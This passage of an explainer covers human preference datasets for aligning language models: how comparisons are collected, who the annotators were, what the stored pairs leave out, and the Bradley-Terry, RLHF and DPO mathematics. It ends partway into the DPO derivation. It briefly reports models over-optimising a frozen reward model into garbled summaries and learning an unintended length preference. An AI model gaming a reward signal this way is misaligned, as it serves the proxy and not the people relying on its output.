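# Fixed human preference datasets for aligning language models, and what they fail to represent

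## What is a fixed preference dataset?

A fixed preference dataset is a stored collection of human choices between pairs of texts, usually written by a language model. Developers collect the choices once, train a model to produce more of what people chose, and then release the model without changing it further. *Scaling Up AI Alignment* (Singh, 2026) lists this method among the main current approaches to alignment, the design of AI systems that serve human goals and values.

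### From predicting text to answering people

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, where a piece is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing one piece according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first pretrain the model. They run it on an enormous amount of existing text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the piece that came next in the text.

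A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but that does not make it a good assistant. If someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, the model may answer, or it may add three more questions about carpets, because many web pages contain lists of questions. OpenAI's account of its 2020 work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes a mismatch between the objective of pretraining, which is to imitate human writing, and what users want, which is high-quality answers. A model that imitates careless writers will write carelessly, and it may also make false statements where it lacks the facts.

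One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pay people to write good responses (the text a model returns) to prompts (the text a user gives it), then train the model on those responses. But good responses take time and skill to write, and for some prompts few people could write one at all.

Judging an answer is easier than writing one. Someone who could not write a decent poem can still read two and say which is better. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it. Comparisons also suit questions with no correct answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Singh traces the preference for comparisons back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, and adds that they still take considerable human effort. The advantage shrinks when a judgement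 needs research. OpenAI pointed out in 2020 that some answers would take people a long time to check, and a quick choice between two such answers is much less useful.

### One preference pair

An annotator is a person, paid or volunteer, who judges responses for a dataset. The responses they judge are called candidate responses. The basic unit of the dataset is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

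| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My sister lost her job this morning. What should I text her? |
| Chosen response | "I'm so sorry, that's horrible news. I'm free tonight if you want to talk, or we can watch something silly and not talk about it at all." |
| Rejected response | "Sorry to hear about the job. Ask whether they owe you severance, and apply for unemployment benefit this week. I can help with your CV on Saturday." |

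This record doesn't include the annotator's reason for the choice. An annotator who imagined a sister with rent due on Friday could reasonably have picked the other response. Training still treats the pair as evidence that responses like the chosen one should become more probable after similar prompts. A single pair changes a model very little, so developers collect many of them; the 2020 summarisation dataset held more than 64,000 comparisons.

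Developers train language models on the pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

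### What stays fixed

In the fixed setting three things hold still: the collected choices, the reward model where there is one, and the released weights.

The dataset records which responses particular people chose, from particular candidates, at a particular time. It stays the same even if an annotator later changes her mind or people start sending new kinds of prompts.

The reward model's weights stay fixed while the policy trains against it. It gives a response the same score throughout training, even if the policy has begun to produce a kind of writing that no annotator ever saw. OpenAI tested the effect by training several policies to optimise the reward model's score to different degrees and asking annotators to evaluate their summaries. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation made the summaries worse. For example, a badly over-optimised summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wondered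 whether he was too old to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and got worse as it went on.

The released weights are the policy's weights at the end of training, and nothing users type changes them. Responses still vary because the model chooses its words partly at random and responds to the text it is given, including a request to be blunter. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions custom instructions and memory as product features outside the model. Such features can change what the model reads, but training has already fixed how it responds to that text.

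Training also uses another frozen model, which is easy to confuse with the one users meet. Before preference training starts, developers copy the starting model and keep the copy unchanged as the reference model. In the 2020 work, this was the summariser that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. As the policy changes, the training procedure compares its probabilities with those of the reference model and applies a KL penalty for moving away from them. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model can score sensibly. The reference model is not needed after training. Users meet the policy after its last update, which differs from the reference model only in what preference training has taught it.

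Actual practice is looser than this description. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data, worth about $500,000, in which the supplier delivers several batches, the goals narrow between them, and the buyer discards much of the early data. Developers can also collect new comparisons in rounds, using responses from the partly trained policy, and Singh notes extensions of the standard methods that keep tuning a model as preferences change. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, states that the company may also train on a user's chats if the user presses a feedback button or otherwise agrees. The fixed setting is therefore partly an idealisation, which fits a single released model far better than a company that keeps collecting data and replacing its models.

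### Where the method came from

In 1952, long before language models, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for turning paired comparisons into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, as it is now called, assumes that every item has a score and that the chance of someone choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If people usually choose A over B and B over C, the method scores all three and predicts how often people would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared those two. Lambert calls this model the backbone of reward modelling, since it lets a developer derive scores from choices alone.

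The most relevant step in bringing human preferences into machine learning came in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A video game's score can serve as this reward, but most things people want done have no score. Christiano and colleagues showed a person two short clips of a system playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip looked better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and used its output as the reward for training the system. The system learned to play many of the games well without access to the score. The data were not fixed, since people kept judging new clips as the system improved.

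Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wrote that most earlier work on learning rewards had used simulated environments, whereas people often express complex information about values in ordinary language. They trained models to continue passages and to summarise articles. The results depended heavily on the annotators, and OpenAI later reported that they often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average.

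The 2020 project was a larger and more careful attempt at summarisation, using Reddit posts. It followed the four steps that became standard: training an initial model on human-written examples, collecting comparisons, training a reward model, and training the policy against it. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from a 12-billion-weight model trained only on written examples. They preferred a 6.7-billion-weight version's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 70% of the time.

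Some of that advantage came from length. The annotators tended to favour longer summaries. The models learned this preference from the annotators' choices, although nobody had meant to teach it, and wrote the longest summaries the researchers allowed. Correcting for length reduced the 70% to 65%, so most of the gain remained.

OpenAI acknowledged a more basic limit of human feedback. The method can train a model toward a behaviour that someone has already defined, but it does not determine what that behaviour should be. Summaries were a fairly easy case. For tasks where people might disagree about the right behaviour, the company thought that its own researchers' judgements were probably the wrong standard, and that people from the affected groups should help define good behaviour and work as annotators. Two years later, it used the same method to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT,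 to follow general instructions, and such disagreement became hard to avoid.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF alongside two other forms of reinforcement learning for language models. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a response without an annotator, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model judge each response against it and combine the results into a score. Even in mathematics, automatic checks may not cover everything a developer cares about, such as the style or length of a correct answer.

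*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision outside domains with checkable answers. It cites work in which rubrics did better than preference-trained reward models at teaching models to follow instructions. That is some reason to expect rubrics to replace preferences more often, but not yet a strong one, because researchers have rarely had both kinds of judgement from the same experts on the same tasks, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

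A language model can also take the annotator's place. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), three openly available models each ranked candidate responses using a constitution, a written statement of principles. The study then fitted a reward, a weighted sum of scores for different behaviours, to each model's rankings. On a test of helpfulness and harmfulness, the rewards from two of the three models agreed with established reward models about as often as the established models agreed with one another; the third agreed less closely. Replacing the annotator removes much of the cost of human labour, but the model still ranks a limited set of responses, and training still compresses the rankings into a score.

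Laboratories' own documents show that they still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June, states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection" as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The July training summary for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data, for images as well as text, among the material for reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not say there how much of this data came from people and how much from models, so it is unclear from these documents how much the human comparisons matter.

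According to the same system card, Claude's later training aims to produce behaviour that matches the values in Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In documents like these, company staff address the question that the 2020 work left open. They decide what good behaviour is and write it down, with some public input, instead of leaving it to emerge from thousands of separate choices.

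Writing down the intended behaviour does not train a model to follow it. OpenAI called the Model Spec a target for training and evaluation, and wrote that no single method teaches everything in it. In its own tests, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Comparisons are still one way to teach a model the behaviour the document describes, since a laboratory can instruct annotators to choose the response that better fits its principles. Outsiders cannot easily judge how faithfully the annotators' choices carry those principles into the model. Lambert describes the link between the data and the behaviour as largely unaudited, and the collection of preference data as the most opaque part of the process.

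## How are the comparisons collected, and what is recorded?

Most collection happens in private, but seven projects have described theirs in enough detail for an outsider to follow a comparison from the prompt to the stored preference pair. Three come from companies that were training their own models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains how OpenAI gathered choices between summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covers InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) presents Anthropic's collection of judged conversations, which researchers call HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless".

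The other four had different aims. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford built Stanford Human Preferences in 2023 from votes on Reddit, without asking anyone to make comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analyses the first nine months of the public website of the same name, which ranks language models by visitors' votes. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people from many countries to study how their preferences differ. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents comparisons that NVIDIA released for anyone to train on.

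| Dataset | Comparisons | Who judged | Languages | Judgements per pair | Identity and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | English | Usually 1 | Each annotator had an account; OpenAI sent out work in batches |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 training prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs each | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Over 96% English | Not stated | OpenAI knew its annotators; no dates described |
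| HH-RLHF, 2022 | About 162,000 | US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus Upwork contractors | English | 1 | Anonymous survey with no link to choices; three collection phases |
| Stanford Human Preferences, 2023 | 385,563 | Reddit users | English | Net votes of many users | Voters unknown; times of comments but not of votes |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 website visitors | 149, with 77% of conversations in English | 1 | The website tracked IP addresses and votes over time |
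| PRISM, 2024 | 68,371 scored responses | 1,500 paid participants | English | 1 | Pseudonymous ID with a personal profile; one month of collection |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 | Over 6,400 annotators from Scale AI and Translated | English and 13 others | 3 to 5 | Countries reported as totals; annotation began in August 2024 |

These figures come from each dataset's own paper or, for Stanford's, its dataset card. Other sources can give very different counts. For HH-RLHF, Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations and Stanford lists 91,000 examples, probably because they counted different things. Chatbot Arena has also grown since, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million votes.

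### Where the prompt comes from

In HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, people typed their own questions into a chat window and then judged the responses. Anthropic's instructions to its annotators include the example of someone who has a cat, has just got a dog, and wants to know how to introduce them. Because people asked the questions themselves, they knew what they wanted from the answers, even if they never wrote it down.

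For InstructGPT, one person wrote the prompt and another, a contractor, judged the responses. About 80% of the training prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to infer what the customer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong. One of their example prompts is just "start with where". The contractors wrote the remaining prompts, because customers had rarely sent plain instructions to earlier models and OpenAI needed some to get started.

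OpenAI's summarisation work used Reddit posts as prompts and kept only those from forums that a general reader could follow. HelpSteer3-Preference took its prompts from two existing collections of conversations with ChatGPT. Its annotators flagged and skipped any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and any request for unsafe content, even for use in a novel. The guidelines give the example of a person asking what to do about feeling depressed. The dataset therefore has no comparisons for some of the questions where a bad answer could do the most damage. PRISM sought out difficult subjects. It asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values, and two about something people in their community or country disagree on.

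### Who picks the candidate responses

Annotators almost never choose which outputs they compare. Stiennon and colleagues drew candidate summaries from successive versions of their own models, simpler baselines and the Reddit users' own summaries. They had no systematic plan for the mix and chose what seemed best at the time. InstructGPT's annotators mostly compared responses from models that had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

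In HH-RLHF the two responses could come from different models or from the same one. During the second phase of collection, the system generated several responses, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the first phase's comparisons selected among them. The first annotators' choices thus affected which responses later annotators compared. In the last phase Anthropic put newly trained models into the interface about once a week for five weeks.

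Chatbot Arena favours pairs of models with similar performance because they are the hardest to rank. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) adds that the platform changes how often each model appears as it adds and retires models, so a model's opponents may change within months. HelpSteer3-Preference drew responses from 17 models and paired two different models for each prompt. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues showed participants responses from up to four models to the opening prompt. The model whose response the participant preferred then continued the conversation alone, giving two responses at each turn, which were more alike than the opening responses. Every model was told to stay within 50 words because length can sway a choice.

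People wrote all the responses in Stanford Human Preferences, and some of the responses don't answer the question. In the example on the dataset card, a cook needs to take apart ten pounds of raspberries seed by seed. One comment suggests an enzyme, but the other explains that raspberry stains fade.

Anthropic made one exception to the rule that annotators choose only from the responses they are shown. Late in the project, it let its Upwork contractors rewrite a response and recorded the rewritten version as better than the original. These rewrites affected less than 10% of the last phase's data.

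### What the instructions ask for

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI hired annotators to compare summaries because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They wanted the annotators to choose as they would, and defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. New annotators practised on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The dataset therefore reflects the researchers' taste in summaries at least as much as the annotators'.

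Instructions can also reverse an annotator's choice. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. When a customer asks for something harmful, an annotator with the same views could therefore choose a response that complies under the training instructions and one that refuses under the evaluation instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truth and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They had put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required deciding when a model should refuse, which they left for later work.

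Anthropic largely left its annotators to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its longer instructions did set some limits, using responses to the question about the cat and dog as examples. Anthropic praised a response that suggested introducing the animals slowly and giving each a place to retreat to. It condemned one that gave similar advice but credited it to the assistant's son Cody, since a language model has no son. It also warned annotators that the model invents web addresses, but Bai and colleagues found that annotators often preferred responses with links that led nowhere. This suggests that annotators did little fact-checking, as Bai and colleagues had expected.

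For the harmlessness comparisons, just over a quarter of the total, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response. A developer who wants a harmless model has to reverse those choices before training. Each conversation continued from the response the annotator picked, so conversations tended to get worse as they went on, and few in the dataset recovered. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have annotators pick the better response.

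PRISM gave no definition of a good response, because its purpose was to record each participant's own standard.

The training a supplier gives its annotators may matter as much as the written rules. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI judged the general, scientific and programming parts, and mostly called one response "better" than the other. Annotators from Translated judged the multilingual part, and more often stayed near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would leave less difference between the responses. The multilingual and programming prompts came from the same collection, yet only the programming ones received strong verdicts. This suggests that the supplier explains the difference, but it is not conclusive, because programming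 and multilingual prompts also differ in many other ways.

### How the annotator answers

Chatbot Arena gives voters four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they could not get many thousands of strangers to grade consistently.

Other projects collected more detailed judgments. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no tie, so every annotator had to lean one way. Annotators who found the responses equally good or equally bad were told to press a button near the middle. HelpSteer3-Preference used six steps, also without a tie, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction, and added an option for "neither response is valid". OpenAI's nine-point scale for summaries instead measured how confident the annotator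 was that one summary was better, which can be high even when the difference is small.

InstructGPT's annotators first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ranking takes less work than comparing each pair separately, but all 36 pairs come from one person in a single sitting and provide much less evidence than 36 separate judgements.

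PRISM used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. Kirk and colleagues point out that scores can be turned into a ranking later but can't be recovered from one, since scores of 90 and 85 produce the same preference pair as scores of 90 and 10. However, the slider takes more thought, its answers are noisier, and one person's 70 may be another's 50.

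For Stanford Human Preferences, nobody was asked to compare comments, so the researchers inferred preferences from Reddit scores. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Earlier comments tend to score higher regardless of quality because more people read them. The researchers therefore counted a comment as preferred only if it appeared later and still had the higher score. This removes the advantage of being early, but Reddit displays the scores, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high one. According to Stanford's dataset card, the preferences might have been different if people had voted independently.

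### Quality checks

The most common check on annotators is whether they agree with the people running the project. OpenAI measured this agreement throughout its summarisation work and fired the weakest performers. For InstructGPT, it screened candidates beforehand on how often they agreed with researchers about rankings and about which texts were sensitive, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on each. Such a test removes careful people with different standards as well as careless ones.

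Anthropic instead kept annotators who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model, conjecturing that they would also judge well. It had tested peer review, in which annotators rated one another's conversations, but people who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choices were harder. Bai and colleagues concluded that agreement was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation.

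Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected three to five judgements per pair. They discarded the sample if any annotator had called both responses invalid, and otherwise kept the three scores that were closest together. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the sample as too subjective or badly judged. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.

If five annotators score a pair 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), the three closest scores are the 3s. The pair therefore enters the dataset with an overall score of 3, just as it would if all five had agreed. If three annotators answer 1, 1 and −1, the average is one third, which rounds to zero, so a two-to-one majority becomes a tie. The procedure removes slips and careless answers, but without distinguishing them from sincere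 disagreement.

### From an answer to a preference pair

Most training methods use only the preference pair. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) represents it as a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one.

The woman with the new dog might think both responses are sensible and lean towards the second because it is shorter, or she might think the first would get the cat killed. In both cases, her triple would contain the same question and the same two responses.

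The strength of the annotator's preference is lost first. Anthropic left out comparisons at the weakest setting and treated all the others as equal. This may or may not do harm, but some evidence suggests that strength is worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model learned less from low-confidence choices than from confident ones, but got worse when those choices were left out. On cooking questions, Stanford's researchers got more accurate predictions by training only on pairs where one comment had at least twice the other's score, though they also limited the number of pairs per post, which may explain part of the gain. Afzali and colleagues trained a small language model on some of the human choices, used it to label the other pairs, and gave more weight to the labels it predicted with more confidence. On HH-RLHF, this method worked better with 30% of the human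 choices than standard DPO did with all of them, though a separate reward model scored the results, not people. Together, these results favour keeping the weak choices but giving them less weight, which is easier if the dataset still includes the annotator's own rating.

Developers also leave ties out of reward model training. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark similar responses as tied, then dropped the ties before training. NVIDIA publishes its ties but does not train its reward models on them. Ties are useful because they give a reward model direct examples of responses that deserve about the same score. A preference pair cannot record a vote of "both are bad", so a developer who converts such a vote into a pair has to label a bad response as the chosen one.

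Annotators' reasons are collected less often. HelpSteer3-Preference asked for a sentence or two on each choice, and PRISM's participants wrote an average of 29 words about each conversation. OpenAI's website for comparing summaries had a space for explanations. The triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response has no field for these comments.

The record also omits who made the choice. OpenAI and Anthropic surveyed their annotators anonymously, which protects them but means nobody can check whether, for instance, older annotators preferred different responses. PRISM links every score, through a pseudonymous ID, to the participant's age, country, religion and own description of their values.

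Losing the date of each comparison matters because conditions change during a project. OpenAI revised InstructGPT's instructions, and Anthropic's pool of annotators changed. One dataset can therefore mix choices made under different rules, and without dates nobody can separate them. The summarisation team checked for shifts in annotators' preferences by including, in most batches, comparisons between the same baseline model's summaries and human-written ones. It generally found no change beyond noise.

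### Who the annotators have been

The early annotators were few and well educated. Of the 21 summarisation annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and 89% had a degree. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants to name the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive topics.

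Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and they produced about 80% of its data. Of the 115 general workers who answered its survey, 82% were white and 64% had a college degree. Of the 28 respondents from the select group, who got the high-priority work, 68% were white and 71% had a college degree. The number of workers overstates the variety of opinion in the data, because when Anthropic first looked for workers to keep, it found that about 20 had produced roughly 80% of the data.

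Later projects recruited more widely. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, and Kirk and colleagues set quotas so that active European and North American workers would not crowd out everyone else. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the data, describes British and American samples of 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Matching was possible only in those two countries, so it tilted the dataset towards them. PRISM's participants still skew white, Western and educated, and all speak English.

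HelpSteer3-Preference has the largest paid workforce of the seven, with annotators in 77 countries or regions, but their locations vary by task. For general prompts, 85% of annotators were in the United States, Britain or Canada. For programming, where NVIDIA required work experience in software, the largest groups were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). For multilingual prompts, the largest group was in mainland China (13%). The scientific part required a relevant degree, which makes sense for checking a chemistry answer but narrows the range of people whose preferences about explanations are recorded.

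Much less is known about the volunteers. The languages visitors use on Chatbot Arena give a rough idea of where they come from. Stanford's researchers had no demographic figures for the Reddit forums they used, and could say only that Reddit's users as a whole are disproportionately male and from rich, Western, English-speaking countries.

### Commercial collection

Far less is public about the data behind current commercial models. Lambert reports that the buyer and the supplier agree on detailed instructions for every task, which people outside the laboratory normally don't see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data. Suppliers have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with large budgets, so a university group could struggle to buy comparable data even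 if it had the money. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the best example of open human data with a published method.

A little more is known about the suppliers. Scale AI provided annotators for OpenAI's summaries, for InstructGPT and for most of HelpSteer3-Preference, so its recruitment and training may have influenced several models from different companies. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge responses, either directly or through suppliers.

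Companies can also get comparisons from their own users. ChatGPT has shown some users two responses side by side, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These users usually get no instructions about what counts as better. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has built a business on votes from the public. Lambert puts its annual revenue rate at about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling tests to companies.

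Outside researchers still depend on the old public datasets. For example, when Afzali and colleagues tested their method in 2026, two of their three data sources were HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summarization dataset from 2020.

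## How is a language model trained on the comparisons?

RLHF and DPO both use the stored triples (x, y⁺, y⁻) to change the language model's weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and use a reward model's scores to select or steer the language model's output. Both kinds of method usually assume the Bradley-Terry model.

### From choices to scores

Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator chooses y₁ over y₂ is

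P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives a shorter form:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

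Take the earlier pair about the sister who lost her job. Suppose a reward model gives the sympathetic response a score of 1.2 and the practical one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator chooses the sympathetic response is 0.73. Training needs a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. Here the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the choice the annotator actually made. She chose the sympathetic response, so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If she had chosen the practical one, it would have been −log 0.27 = 1.31. For a whole dataset, the loss is the average over all pairs:

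L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower this average. Each pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down with a strength of 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice, so surprising choices change the model more than expected ones. The strength is 0.27 if the annotator chose the sympathetic response, and 0.73 in the opposite direction if she chose the practical one.

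If this were the only pair, the loss would keep falling as the scores moved further apart, but conflicting choices prevent this. If 100 annotators judged the pair and 73 chose the sympathetic response, the average loss would be lowest at a score difference of log(73/27), or almost exactly 1. Few datasets have 100 judgements of one pair, so training mostly balances conflicting choices across similar pairs.

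The difference in scores thus measures how reliably people choose one response, not how much they care about the choice. The difference is 4.6 if 99 people in 100 prefer the version of a letter without a stray comma, but 0.4 if 60 in 100 prefer one piece of advice about leaving a marriage to another.

The formula also links separate comparisons. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each score difference is 1. A's score is then 2 higher than C's, so they should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit a group that usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

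The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 has no consistent meaning across prompts. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the responses its annotators had written averaged zero.

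The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced, so that it produces a single number instead of a probability for every possible next piece of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a reward model of 6 billion weights that OpenAI used even for its 175-billion-weight policy, because the smaller model took less compute and training a reward model at the full size could be unstable. NVIDIA's reward models for HelpSteer3-Preference started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Wang and colleagues trained them with a scaled version of the loss, in which stronger verdicts count for more, so the models learn from some of the information that a bare preference pair leaves out.

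They also tried reward models that write a critique of a response before scoring it. These were more accurate at picking the better response in tests, but each judgement took over a hundred times as much computation. That is a serious obstacle in RLHF, which needs a score for every response the policy generates during training.

### The RLHF objective

In RLHF, the policy is trained to get high scores from the reward model, while the KL penalty keeps it from drifting into text like the garbled gymnastics summary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty also preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

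If π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model, the objective is to choose π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the same responses. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to generate a response, that response contributes log 2, or about 0.69, weighted by how often the policy generates it. If the two models have identical probabilities, the divergence is zero. The weight β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each unit of divergence.

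This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof for any single prompt has four steps.

1. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so it fits inside the same average as the reward. The task is to maximise the average of r − β log(π/π₀).
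2. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β, which is the same as the average of log[π / (π₀ · exp(r/β))].
3. The quantity π₀ · exp(r/β) does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum Z gives a proper probability distribution; call it q. The task is now to minimise the average of log(π/q), minus log Z.
4. The policy has no effect on Z. What remains is the KL divergence between π and q, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore q, the solution above.

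*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the result as a tilt of the starting policy towards outputs with higher scores. Training multiplies the reference model's odds of one response over another by exp(difference in scores / β). Suppose the reference model is four times as likely to write the practical response about the sister as the sympathetic one, and the scores are still 0.2 and 1.2.

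| β | Odds multiplied by | Sympathetic response's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

At β = 1 the practical response is still more likely, even though most annotators would reject it, because the reference model gave it such a high probability. At β = 0.1 its probability is close to zero, although 27 annotators in 100 would choose it. The scores are the same in every row, so the developer's choice of β determines how far the trained model reflects a minority's preference. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5.

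The solution also cannot make use of responses that the reference model never produces. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero, however good it is.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because that would require a score for every possible text. Developers instead approximate the solution by trial and error, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The algorithm then updates the policy to make responses that did better than expected more probable, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI ran a million of these cycles for its summarisation policy. For the version with 6.7 billion weights, the reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to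 320 specialised processors running for a day.

This training can also damage other abilities. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, the model it started from, on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text, and annotators liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without them.

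### From the objective to DPO

The solution gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues start by solving it for the reward instead. Any policy can then be treated as the best policy for some reward, so a developer can fit the policy to the choices without building a reward model.

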